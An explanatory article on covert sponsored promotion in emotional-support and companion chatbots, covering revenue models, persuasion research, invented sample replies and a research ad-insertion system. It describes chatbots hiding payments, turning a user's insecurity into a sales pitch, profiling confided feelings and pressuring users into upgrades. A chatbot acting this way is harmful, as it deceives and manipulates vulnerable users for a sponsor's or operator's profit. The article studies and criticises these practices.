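# Covert Product Promotion in Emotional-Support Chatbots

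## Emotional support from chatbots and the ways it is paid for

An emotional-support chatbot is any chatbot that a person uses for comfort, companionship or help with feelings, whether or not its maker intended that use. Many are free to start using, so the operator (the company that runs the chatbot) has to earn money from the minority of users who subscribe, from advertisers, or from businesses whose products the chatbot recommends. A recommendation that earns money for the operator or a partner is a sponsored recommendation. It becomes covert promotion when nobody tells the user about the money, or when the user is unlikely to notice the disclosure. For example, someone who writes at midnight about not being able to sleep, and receives a few kind sentences and the name of a meditation app, has no obvious reason to wonder whether the app's maker paid for the recommendation.

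The best-documented chatbot adverts, those in OpenAI's ChatGPT, are labelled and separate from the reply. Most of the evidence on covert promotion comes from experiments in which researchers made a chatbot do it, which does not establish that chatbots on the market do it too.

### What the user is talking to

The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue a piece of writing with plausible next words. In a chat, that piece of writing is the conversation so far. Further training steers the model towards useful and agreeable answers.

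The operator usually places a system prompt before the user's first message. This is a set of standing instructions that users normally never see. It can set the chatbot's name and tone, rule out certain subjects, or describe products the operator would like the chatbot to mention. The model generates each reply from both the system prompt and the conversation, so an operator can change what millions of people read by editing a paragraph. Users cannot tell from a reply which parts of it were influenced by that paragraph.

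People look for comfort in three kinds of product. The first is general assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, which people use for homework and coding as well as for personal problems, such as an argument with a partner. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a study by two American consumer groups, points out that their makers did not design them for mental-health support, although they are the ones most people use for it.

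Companion chatbots offer a lasting character and a continuing relationship. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes three layers that developers add to the language model: a definition of the persona, a store of memories about the user, and cues that make the output seem human. On Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, these cues include typing indicators, programmed pauses and a voice that says "um", according to court documents from 2024. The service has more than 20 million monthly users and over 18 million user-created characters.

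Mental-health apps are the third kind, and their developers do intend them to provide support or treatment. Hengesbach and Winters cite a trial of one such bot, which its developers trained on material from current therapy practice. Participants reported fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression. That result is little evidence of how a general assistant or a companion character affects users, even if the character calls itself a therapist.

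Character.AI's terms forbid characters that give medical advice, yet Hengesbach and Winters easily found popular "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters there and tested five. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026) recounts a business-school case study in which executives and investors at Replika, an early companion app, considered turning it into a mental-health app but decided against it. The founder worried about what would follow if a user in crisis came to harm. Replika continued to serve many of the same people without being described as a mental-health app.

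### How many people do this

Estimates run from under 3% to a third or more, mostly because the surveys ask different questions of different people.

The most reliable figures for American adults come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of adults use chatbots and roughly one in four use them daily. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, a breakdown of the same survey, reports that 10% of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* puts use for emotional support at 20% among adults aged 18 to 29 and 2% among those 65 and over.

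*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much higher figure, classing 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". But using a chatbot for amusement is enough to qualify, and that is the most common of the seven qualifying uses, at 66%. Only 32% of these users had discussed their feelings or things on their mind. That is about 9% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 10%.

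Surveys also give higher figures when they count only people who already use AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. The share was almost half among users in severe psychological distress. Pew's 10% of all adults is about a fifth of chatbot users, which is still lower than the study's figure, and the study's broader question may explain the difference.

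Estimates vary even more widely for young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in November, reported a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Advice can be about many things besides feelings, so the 68% doesn't measure how many want comfort. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026), published the same month, described a survey of more than 24,000 secondary-school students in England. Only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of them were also getting help elsewhere. A teenager who chats to a character every evening because the house is quiet would count among Gallup's 33% but might well not be counted in the English survey's 2.7%.

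For advertising, which chatbots people use matters as much as how many people use them. In the Elon survey, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, 64% had used Gemini, and 8% had used Character.AI. The question covered all their chatbot use, so it does not show which products they confided in, though it seems unlikely that most of them used products other than ChatGPT and Gemini for that. The survey also found that 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people, and 46% had complete trust or a lot of trust in the information and advice they got from it.

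### Where the money comes from

With a subscription, the user pays a regular fee, and the operator earns nothing more if that user buys a product such as a weighted blanket. For some mental-health apps, an employer or insurer pays the fee. Character.AI's paid tier costs $9.99 a month. Rijo cites research by Deepsee.io, a firm that checks the quality of advertising space, which puts subscribers below 5% of users across companion apps. At Character.AI's price, 1,000 users would bring in less than $500 a month, and those who don't subscribe would still cost money to serve. Rijo concludes that the pressure to carry advertising is structural.

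Some operators get users to spend money. The app-data firm Appfigures counted $221 million of spending on companion apps up to July 2025, about a dollar per download. A tenth of the apps earned 89% of the revenue. A year later, romantic and adult apps alone earned $162.8 million in six months.

An upsell is an offer of a paid tier or extra to someone who already uses the chatbot. The user pays the operator directly, so the company whose chatbot gives the advice is also the seller. Upsells tend to offer more of the relationship. Character.AI's subscribers get better memory as well as freedom from pop-up adverts, and better memory matters most to users who want the character to remember last week's conversations. xAI, the maker of the Grok assistant, launched its animated companions for paying subscribers. Claypool also describes how, when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in August 2025,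 users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored access for those who paid.

Advertisers pay for the adverts that appear beside a reply. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on August 31 that ChatGPT's adverts were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after their launch. That is at most a dollar a year for each of the more than one billion people who use ChatGPT each week. But the advertising business is growing. By October 21, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the adverts were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

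In ChatGPT, the conversation affects which adverts appear. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one part of the system turns the context of the chat into search queries and numerical representations to find matching adverts, while a language model processes the chat and suggests candidates. Both are separate from the system that writes the reply, and OpenAI's published rules limit the conversations in which adverts may appear. Online advertisers commonly pay for views or clicks, so an operator can earn money before anyone buys anything. Sales still help the operator indirectly, because advertisers whose adverts work return and spend more.

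Smaller operators do not have to build their own advertising systems. Kontext, a company that places adverts inside AI conversations, raised $10 million in 2025, and in June 2026 the advertising firm Taboola opened its own system to outside chatbot developers. Adverts inside a conversation are not necessarily covert, since an advert between two messages can be clearly labelled. Rijo reports a forecast by the research firm EMARKETER that more than 80% of American spending on AI advertising in 2026 would go to adverts next to AI content rather than inside chat interfaces.

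Under a commission, the merchant pays the chatbot's operator only if the user buys. Websites have long earned money this way through affiliate marketing. A reviewer links to a shop, the shop tracks who arrives through the link, and the reviewer gets a share of the price of what they buy. A chatbot's operator could do the same with a link in a reply. Suppose two sleep apps each cost $60 a year and suit the user equally well, but only one pays a 30% commission. The operator earns $18 if the user buys that app and nothing if the user buys the other, so it has a financial incentive to influence which app the chatbot recommends and how warmly.

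Finally, a sponsor could pay for a mention inside the reply, whether or not a sale follows. The operator would then earn money each time the chatbot named the product, and a purchase would matter mainly because it kept the sponsor paying. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay from early 2026 on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, gives the hypothetical example of planning a holiday with an AI whose maker gets a kickback each time it names a hotel chain. The essay presents this as a danger but documents no case of it. The adverts it lists in products from Perplexity, Microsoft, Google and Amazon are evidence only that AI companies want advertising money.

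### When promotion is covert

A chatbot's suggestion counts as covert promotion if the operator or a partner stands to earn money from it and the user can't tell. Contracts and price lists show whether anyone stands to earn money. Whether the user can tell is a matter of degree, since someone who is tired or upset may miss a label that another person reads at once.

| What the user meets | Is money involved? | Can the user tell? | Covert? |
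|---|---|---|---|
| A banner beside the reply, marked as an advert | Yes, from the advertiser | Usually, from the label and the position | No |
| A sponsored product in the reply, with a label | Yes, from the sponsor or merchant | If the user sees and understands the label | Only where the label fails |
| A sponsored product in the reply, with no label | Yes, from the sponsor or merchant | No, short of guessing | Yes |
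| A companion character urging the user to upgrade | Yes, from the user | The price is plain, the reason for the plea may not be | Partly |
| A product that nobody paid the chatbot to name | No | There is no payment to detect | No |

The labelled mention is a form of native advertising, which is advertising designed to resemble the content around it. Its label is a disclosure, a statement that somebody has paid for the mention. Whether the disclosure works depends on its effect on readers, so an operator cannot show that it works just by pointing to the label.

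The companion's upsell is the hardest case to place on the scale. A price of $9.99 a month makes it fairly clear that a company wants the money. But if the character says it would love to remember their talks better, a user may mistake sales copy for the character's own wish. "Partly" seems the right entry because the company is open about the sale but not about the motive behind the character's words.

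An unpaid suggestion can still be bad advice. The model may name a famous brand simply because the brand appears often in its training text, and the user may waste money on it. This is a different problem from covert promotion, and the term would lose its meaning if it covered both.

An unpaid suggestion and an unlabelled paid one can be identically worded. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* mentions "rampant speculation" among ChatGPT users who believe they have seen paid placements in its replies. Their screenshots cannot prove that anyone paid, and a reply that looks ordinary may still contain a paid placement. To find out, someone would have to see the contract or the system prompt. In an experiment, the researchers write the system prompt themselves, so they know which product the chatbot was instructed to sell.

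## How promotion phrased as care differs from an open advertisement

People weigh a suggestion differently once they think someone is selling to them, so it matters whether a suggestion is paid for, even when the payment doesn't change the wording. Marketing researchers have studied this reaction for three decades, and their work suggests that people will be less guarded against a product mentioned in a sympathetic reply than against one advertised in a banner beside it.

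### What happens when people notice a sales attempt

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about selling and use this "persuasion knowledge" to cope with it. An adult who reads "only two left at this price" has probably seen the tactic before and may check another shop.

The model has two parties, an agent who tries to persuade and a target. According to the summary by Nielsen, Bellger and Siems in *The Washing Knowledge Model*, the target draws on knowledge of the topic, of how persuasion works, and of the agent, including the agent's motives. Someone buying a used car may know little about gearboxes but a good deal about car dealers, and so pay a mechanic to inspect the car first. In the model, this also counts as coping, which doesn't have to mean refusing.

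All of this depends on people recognizing the tactic. An action takes on a new meaning once its target sees it as a tactic, which Friestad and Wright call the change of meaning principle. For example, a shop assistant's compliment on a coat is pleasant until the customer remembers that the assistant earns commission.

Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, showed how much recognizing a persuasion attempt can change its effect. They built on an earlier finding that asking people whether they intend to do something good makes them do it more, and asking about something bad makes them do it less. They asked marketing students how likely they were to floss, or to eat fatty food, in the coming week. Some students saw only the question. For others, a small line underneath named a sponsor, either a professional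 medical or dental association or an invented trade group with something to sell. A week later, 205 students reported what they had done.

| What the students saw | Times they flossed | Times they ate fatty food |
|---|---|---|
| No question about this behaviour | 6.41 | 4.33 |
| The question alone | 10.00 | 1.95 |
| The question, from a professional association | 8.30 | 2.85 |
| The question, from a trade group that stood to profit | 1.75 | 3.74 |

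The wording of the question stayed the same throughout. When it seemed to come from a trade group, its effect on eating fatty food shrank and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, and students reported flossing far less than those who got no flossing question. One line of small print seems unlikely to explain so large a drop, and the students were reporting their own behaviour. But a visible profit motive undermined the question's effect on both behaviours, which makes the general pattern easier to believe.

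People who recognise a sales pitch don't always trust the seller less. Isaac and Grayson, in *Beyond Skepticism*, found across four studies that using persuasion knowledge can make a seller more credible, although most earlier research had linked it to scepticism. Recognising a pitch seems to let people adjust their trust in the seller, usually downwards.

### Why a sympathetic reply may not set off that reaction

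Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, found that whether people use persuasion knowledge depends on how easily a selling motive comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare. Their experiments compared people who were mentally busy dealing with a salesperson to onlookers. When the motive was obvious, both groups used persuasion knowledge. When the motive was less obvious, the busy people used that knowledge less than the onlookers did and judged the salesperson more sincere.

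Both factors work against someone confiding in a chatbot, and the usual order of a supportive conversation makes this worse. In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) divide such a conversation into three stages, adapted from a theory of helping skills: exploring the problem, comforting the person, and moving towards action. They warn that advice given before any exploration can offend, and that comfort without any suggestion may not help enough. A suggestion is therefore a proper part of support, and it normally comes after the listening.

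Suppose a user writes late one evening that they look awful in every photo and want to skip a friend's wedding. (The user is invented, as are the product and replies below.) The user has brought up their own feelings, and nobody has approached them with something to sell.

The chatbot asks a question and restates the user's feeling. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) list this sort of validation and reflective prompting among the ways chatbots provide support in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*. In the persuasion model's terms, the user is now learning about the agent, and it seems to be on their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people trusted and relied more on chatbots that sided with them in their personal disputes.

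Meanwhile the user is thinking about the photos, the wedding and what to tell the friend, and has little attention left for how the chatbot makes money. The chatbot then makes a suggestion when a kind friend would make one. If it recommends a product, the user can't distinguish the promotion from advice by its timing or tone.

When a person listens patiently for an hour, the listening is some evidence of goodwill because they gave up their time, whereas an hour of a chatbot's attention costs its operator very little. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the related point that a system can produce warmth and apparent empathy whether or not it is competent.

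This is still a prediction, based partly on research about salespeople, and it may understate people's defences. Isaac and Calder (2025) review the persuasion knowledge model's influence in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, and Nielsen and colleagues credit them with extending the model to people who don't notice a persuasion attempt. Such people may still respond through their general beliefs about the media. For example, a user who distrusts every free app could doubt both the comfort and the product.

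### Four replies to the same worry

Each version of the reply to the wedding message begins, "That sounds miserable, especially before a day you'd like to enjoy. A photo catches a fraction of a second. Your friend has known your face for years and wants it there." The product is Pearlby, a fictional brand of tooth-whitening strips.

| Form | How the reply goes on | What the user does not learn | What the user is likely to infer |
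|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort with a separate banner | The reply ends there. A box below it, marked "Sponsored", shows Pearlby strips. | Perhaps that the conversation influenced the choice of advert | A company wants to sell whitening strips |
| Labelled suggestion | "If one small thing would help you feel readier, some people like whitening strips, such as Pearlby. (Sponsored)" | Whether the chatbot would have mentioned strips without the payment | Strips are a reasonable idea, though somebody paid for the mention |
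| Unlabelled suggestion | The same sentence without the label | That anybody paid | The chatbot chose Pearlby because it suits them |
| Suggestion tied to the insecurity | "But I see why the photos bother you. Teeth are the first thing a camera picks up. A week of Pearlby and you could go without dreading it." | That anybody paid, and that the chatbot has no idea what their teeth look like | Their teeth are a problem, and they need to fix them before the wedding |

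The banner appears after the comforting message is complete, so the user can accept the comfort and ignore the ad. Seeing whitening strips under that particular message may still be unpleasant, but the user knows which words come from an advertiser.

In the labelled suggestion, the chatbot comforts the user and promotes the product in the same voice. A single word in brackets has to distinguish the advertising from the rest of the conversation, as the box did for the banner.

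Removing the label does not make any statement in the reply false, since some people do like whitening strips. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* notes that selective disclosure can change a person's decision while every disclosed fact remains true. Here the reply leaves out the payment. It also leaves out free options that no sponsor has a reason to pay for, such as standing at the back of the group photo or telling the friend about the worry.

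The last version is worse because it turns the user's vague unhappiness into a specific flaw. The user never mentioned their teeth, and by bringing them up the reply takes back its opening reassurance. A "Sponsored" label would disclose the payment but wouldn't remove the insult. A chatbot with no sponsor could also write the same sentences by mistake. Hiding a payment and playing on an insecurity are therefore separate wrongs, although a sponsor's money gives an operator a motive for both.

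### The fake friend

In *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads*, Erickson (2025) calls the underlying problem the "fake friend dilemma", in which users think a chatbot is acting in their interest when it is serving other goals. The word "dilemma" is slightly odd, because a user who suspects nothing doesn't face a difficult choice.

Erickson illustrates the idea with a fictional ChatGPT user who describes low motivation, worthlessness and despair. In the mildest example, a line advertising Serta mattresses follows an ordinary answer about well-being, and the reader can easily see where the advice stops. In the other examples, the product is part of the advice. The chatbot recommends a "refreshing Pepsi" in one, the antidepressant Lexapro in another, and, in the most extreme, Grey Goose vodka as a quick boost for someone who is depressed.

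Erickson staged all of these examples. The replies are real output from GPT-4o, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, but Erickson used carefully written prompts to get them, and the paper includes the initial prompts. Erickson does not claim that ChatGPT gave such answers unprompted. The examples show that a widely used model could write this kind of text on request, but not how often users encounter it or how they would react. The labelled adverts that OpenAI has since introduced look more like the mattress line than the vodka example.

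Erickson calls the Pepsi, Lexapro and vodka replies "overt" advertisements because users have some chance of recognising them, and reserves "covert" for personalised ones. In the example of a covert advert, ChatGPT has learned the user's tastes from earlier chats and mentions their "favorite soft drink, Pepsi". The distinction is useful because a suggestion that fits a person's known habits looks even less like advertising. But none of the replies is labelled as an advert, so all of them would be covert promotion if a sponsor had paid for them.

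A later paper, *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026), extends the idea to political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance. Schneier's *AI and Trust* similarly argues that people will mistake AI services for friends, and that the companies that control those services will take advantage of the mistake. Neither argument depends on the chatbot having intentions. The operator has the commercial motive, and the chatbot's manner keeps the user from thinking about the operator.

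### Whose voice the suggestion borrows

A chatbot can sound like someone other than a friend. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, distinguishes emotional validation, relational caring and functional support (advice and information). Promotion can take any of these forms, and the form affects what the user would have to doubt to resist it.

When a chatbot recommends a product while reassuring a user, the product becomes part of the reassurance, so doubting the product means doubting the comfort. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with AI companions. One participant told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it answered that backing away was a smart way to protect herself. She believed it, trusted it more and began to seek its judgement more often. The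 companion wasn't promoting anything, but her added trust would have made a later product recommendation more persuasive.

**Self-care advice** presents a purchase as a small kindness to oneself. Erickson's Pepsi is an example. A drink or bath oil listed alongside walks and early nights looks as sensible as they do, and it costs so little that the user has hardly any reason to question it.

**A friend's tip** adds a claim of personal experience. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants, lonely while travelling, sent her AI companion a photo of the place, and it told her about a good Hunan restaurant nearby. She found the restaurant and asked how the companion knew of it. It replied that it had eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. There is no sign that anyone paid for the mention. She knew the story was made up, but it still eased her loneliness. So a user can know that she is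 talking to a machine and still not consider that it might be selling her something.

A quasi-clinical recommendation, such as Erickson's Lexapro, borrows a professional's authority on a topic where the user is likely to know least. Moylan and Doherty (2025), in *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, had eight mental-health workers and volunteers try Replika and Wysa, a mental-health app that also sells sessions with human therapists. After some poor replies from Wysa, a crisis-line volunteer wondered whether the app was designed to push people into paying for a therapist. This was only a suspicion, but it shows how hard it is to tell a referral from an upsell when one company provides both.

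**The companion's own wish or need** makes the purchase seem like a favour to the character. This framing is better documented in existing products than the others, though the evidence concerns the chatbot's own paid services rather than outside sponsors. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) cites reports of Replika chatbots using emotional pressure to sell upgrades and exclusive interactions. A trainee psychotherapist in Moylan and Doherty's study described an app that went from being empathetic to "suddenly asking for more money". One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had an AI boyfriend who would angrily block her when they argued. Winning him back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more. The company earned money from these quarrels, though her account cannot establish that it designed them for that purpose.

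Chen and Hiniker call such designs relationship-based deceptive patterns, which exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships so that users act in the product's interest rather than their own. Recognising the motive may not protect users much, because persuasion knowledge helps people discount a seller's claims, and a plea contains hardly any. The participant who found the restaurant suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform nudging her to chat, yet she still worried that he might be the one who needed company.

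### What a counsellor may sell

People who comfort others for a living could exploit the same trust, and their professions have rules against it. In *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots*, Palmer and Schwan (2025) describe the norms for American counsellors, who should avoid extending the relationship with a client beyond its conventional limits, for example by buying things from the client. If they do extend it, they must first document their reasons and the expected drawbacks and benefits.

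What appears to be a draft revision of the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* states that counsellors do not use their role to promote products to clients in ways that are deceptive or coercive, or that exploit the power imbalance in the relationship. The association planned to publish the final version in autumn 2026.

This wording doesn't forbid all promotion. A counsellor could presumably mention a workbook they had written, as long as they said it was theirs and left the client free to ignore it. But disclosure alone would not be enough. A counsellor who told an unhappy client that their teeth were spoiling their photos, and then sold them whitening strips, would be exploiting the relationship even if they declared the profit. By the same standard, a companion character's plea for an upgrade could be wrong even if the price is clearly shown.

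The comparison is imperfect, since a counselling client has entered a professional relationship, while many chatbot users are just chatting. Still, the reasons for the rule apply fairly well to chatbots, because in both cases one side has revealed its weak points and wants the other's approval. However, Palmer and Schwan point out that therapists' professional norms do not bind the developers of therapy chatbots. They expect an unregulated market to push developers towards constant upselling, including of nutritional supplements. They base this on developers' incentives and document no case of a chatbot selling supplements.

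### If the advice is good anyway

A paid suggestion can be a good one. Erickson concedes that Lexapro might help the depressed user, and whitening strips might lead someone to attend a wedding they would have regretted missing. If the product works, a reader may fairly ask what the user loses by not knowing about the payment.

Promotion phrased as care leaves users unable to judge how much a recommendation is worth. When a user cannot assess a product directly, a seemingly impartial adviser's choice of it is evidence in its favour. If the adviser was paid to recommend the product, that choice can stop being evidence, even though the product is the same.

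Suppose, hypothetically, that whitening strips would help 20 of every 100 people who write in with this kind of worry. An unpaid chatbot with decent judgement suggests strips to 15 of those 20, and mistakenly to 5 of the other 80. Strips help 15 of the 20 people who get the suggestion, so a user who gets it can be 75% confident that they will work. Then a sponsor pays, and the chatbot suggests strips to all 100. The suggestion no longer helps identify who would benefit, so users should be only 20% confident. The 20 people whom strips would help still get good advice, but all 100 will be far too confident if they believe that the chatbot made the suggestion with them in mind.

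The calculation also shows when the objection holds. If the chatbot makes its choice before the operator adds a link that pays commission, the same 20 people get the suggestion and 75% is still correct, because the commission has not affected the advice. But users cannot check that the system works this way, and the commission gives the operator a continuing reason to change it.

A better argument for silence is that disclosure can put people off something that would help them. The students in Williams and colleagues' experiment flossed less when a dental trade group seemed to be asking about it, and a depressed user might likewise reject a useful treatment because it was labelled "Sponsored". That would be a real harm, but an operator that profits from the sale has a conflict of interest in deciding whether its users are better off not knowing. It could explain its recommendation alongside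 the label, or take no money for recommendations in such conversations. Isaac and Grayson's results also suggest that users who know about the motive will not always distrust the advice.

### A test for when a suggestion misleads

Checking each statement for truth is not enough, because the unlabelled Pearlby reply contains nothing false. Legal tests of deception have their own wording, but three questions deal with most cases:

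1. Why would a user in this state of mind think that the chatbot is making the suggestion?
2. Would the chatbot make it to this user, in the same terms, if nobody stood to earn money from it?
3. If not, would knowing that give the user a reason to treat the suggestion differently?

A suggestion is misleading when the user thinks it is for their benefit, but money influenced it and knowing this would give them reason to reconsider.

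The operator, unlike the user, can answer the second question by experiment. It can run the same conversation a few hundred times with and without the sponsor's instructions in the system prompt, then compare how often the product appears and how warmly the chatbot describes it. A single pair of replies would prove little because a model's answers vary between runs.

The wedding banner passes because the user knows an advertiser is behind it. The labelled suggestion passes only for users who noticed and understood the label, since the first question is about what the user actually thinks. The unlabelled suggestion fails unless the chatbot would have mentioned Pearlby just as often, and in the same terms, without the payment. In that case the promotion is still covert, and the user might resent it if they found out, but they have not misjudged the advice.

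A companion's plea for an upgrade misleads a user who believes the character itself wants the upgrade. Another user may know that the company wants the money, and so not be misled, but pay anyway to avoid hurting the character. The plea is still wrong in that case because it pressures the user, but the test does not measure pressure or cruelty. A clearly labelled version of the remark about teeth could therefore pass.

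## How a sponsored product gets into a supportive reply

When a user says they want to skip a wedding, software can choose a sponsor that suits the message. The language model can then write both the comfort and the recommendation, so no person has to write an advert for that user.

*Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot built at the University of Michigan that works this way. The researchers tried it on everyday tasks such as meal plans and cover letters rather than emotional support, but the steps would be much the same. They knew of no company that had published how its own system worked, so they based theirs on ordinary web advertising, in which companies bid to reach people with particular interests. An earlier version of the paper, *GenAI Advertising* (2024), gives the technical details.

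### From message to advert

In slides on *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang follows a request for a nine-day Seoul itinerary through the system. A language model first sorts the request into one of 25 broad topics, in this case travel, and then into the closest of 576 narrower ones. It sorts again only when the conversation changes subject.

Next, the system picks a sponsor. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to list 6,556 brands and organisations across all topics, and one researcher checked the list by hand. Ten sponsors from the list act as bidders for each topic. The system draws one at random, in this example Expedia, and keeps it until the topic changes. No money is involved, so the system can't show which sponsor would win a real auction.

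Another part builds a profile of the user from their messages. The traveller's profile reads "Male, Mid-30s, Interested in travel", and later messages can add an occupation and personality traits. The profile affects both the choice of product and how the chatbot presents it.

The model then receives the request, the profile and a description of the product, with instructions to mention the product only where it is relevant and to blend it into the answer. Because the description comes with the request, the model can recommend a brand that never appeared in its training text. The promotion can be easy to miss. In one example where LinkedIn is the sponsor, a user asks for help making a personal website, and the chatbot puts a LinkedIn address into the code as a placeholder link.

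Finally, in the version with a disclosure, a blue "Sponsored" link appears at the bottom right of the reply. Users who click it see the profile the chatbot has built of them, which products it has advertised, and why. An operator could leave this link out without changing any other part of the system.

### Profiling from what people confide

Even dull requests reveal something about the user. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) suggest that someone who asks for quick weeknight dinner recipes may well be a working parent. They add that a chatbot could keep asking questions until it had the information it needed.

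A supportive conversation requires less guesswork because the user with the wedding photos has stated both the insecurity and the occasion. A good listener would ask how long the photos have bothered them and whether anything else is wrong, and the answers would also fill in an advertising profile. The user can't tell from the questions whether the chatbot is asking in order to support them, to profile them for advertising, or both.

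The Michigan profiles came from no more than 30 minutes of use. A companion chatbot with months of memories would have far more material, though the researchers did not study longer use.

The operator also has to decide when to advertise. *Advertising in the Age of AI Conversations*, an article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, points out that a platform learns more about a user's preferences as a chat goes on. Waiting can therefore produce a better match between product and user. In a supportive conversation, it also means the product appears once the user has revealed the most.

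ChatGPT uses conversations to target adverts, and Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) report in *Monetizing Intelligence* that Meta also uses people's exchanges with its AI features to personalise adverts across its apps. The profiling half of the Michigan system therefore has commercial counterparts, but this is not evidence that these companies promote products covertly.

### What the adverts did to the answers

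Tang and colleagues ran their system on 1,000 chats sampled from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 433 of the replies contained the sponsor's product. This rate depends partly on how often the operator sets adverts to appear. For comparison, Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads are showing up* reports a test of 500 questions in ChatGPT's mobile app. About one in five questions that opened a new conversation brought up an advert, which appeared as a link button below the reply.

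The researchers also compared GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with and without the advertising instructions on six standard tests, leaving out the profiling. Four scores changed by less than one percentage point, and two of those went up. General knowledge fell from 64.6% to 62.2%, a drop of about six questions in 250, and coding fell from 30.8% to 28.2%, or about four problems in 164. Tang and Shin later put the loss at 3% to 4% on many tasks.

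Such tests reveal little about advertising, because a multiple-choice question or a sum gives a chatbot no opportunity to promote a product. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that existing tests were not designed for replies containing adverts, so they developed a separate set, *GEM-Bench*. An operator could add promotion to a chatbot and still truthfully report that its scores on the existing tests had hardly changed.

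On 80 open-ended conversational tasks, however, with GPT-4o as the judge, the advertising version scored lower in every category. Part of that drop may come from the judge, since *NaiAD* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lists strictness towards commercial content among the known biases of language models that grade text. People in the Michigan experiment, by contrast, rated GPT-4o's replies as more helpful when they contained unlabelled adverts.

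### Inserting the advert during writing or afterwards

The Michigan system writes the answer and the advert together. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating them. The model first writes a complete reply without advertising. The platform then inserts an advert between two passages, using wording that the advertiser submitted earlier and the platform has had time to check. The reply's own sentences do not change, and the platform can mark exactly where the advert begins and ends.

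Under this method, the wedding reply would keep its reassurance, but the model could not add the remark about teeth. Outsiders could also inspect the adverts more easily. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) notes that advertisers have traditionally shown the same fixed content to large groups of people, so a journalist or regulator can find a copy. When a model writes new wording for each user, the only copy may be in one person's chat.

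Fixed wording can also sound abrupt, and some researchers are working on smoother transitions. Zhang and colleagues paired 1,986 real user requests with the closest match from a pool of advertising scripts, then had a language model write reasoning to connect each pair. In one of the four groups of reasoning, which they call "Emotional & Psychological Bridging", the model identifies the feeling behind a request and presents the product as a way to relieve or enhance it.

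In one of Zhang and colleagues' top-scoring examples, a user asks for a description of an uplifting video. The reply assures viewers that they are worthy of good things, then promotes a Covergirl lip colour as "beauty that feels like self-care, not effort". The researchers class this as a lifestyle match rather than an emotional one. The example comes close to a paid suggestion presented as comfort, although the user was not confiding in anyone and the researchers want all such adverts labelled.

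Models can also learn to do this better. Training one model on 10,014 of the researchers' examples raised its average score for relevance from 59% to 85% of the maximum, and its score for likely clicks from 54% to 67%.

### What a mention is worth

Ten random bidders were enough for an experiment, but a business would want the sponsor that pays best. The basic calculation is:

expected revenue = bid × probability of a click or sale

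The bid is what the sponsor pays each time the click or sale happens. For example, an $18 commission is worth 9 cents per mention if one user in 200 buys. The table applies the formula to three invented sponsors and two users, one who asks what to wear to a wedding and one who sends the message about looking awful in every photo. All the numbers in the table are made up.

| Sponsor | Bid per click | Chance of a click, clothes question | Expected revenue | Chance of a click, photo message | Expected revenue |
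|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearlby strips | $2.00 | 2% | 4 cents | 5% | 10 cents |
| Dress hire | $1.50 | 4% | 6 cents | 4% | 6 cents |
| Photo-editing app | $0.50 | 6% | 3 cents | 6% | 3 cents |

Dress hire wins the first conversation and Pearlby wins the second, although no sponsor has changed its bid. If sponsors pay what they bid, the operator's expected revenue rises from 6 cents to 10 cents.

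Many auctions charge the winner less than its bid. Xu and colleagues use a standard design in which each winner pays an amount equal to the value that the other advertisers lose because it won. When there is only one space to fill, the winner pays the runner-up's value. Dress hire would then pay the equivalent of 4 cents per mention, or $1.00 per click, and Pearlby 6 cents, or $1.20 per click. The operator still earns more when the user is unhappy, but it gains 2 cents instead of 4.

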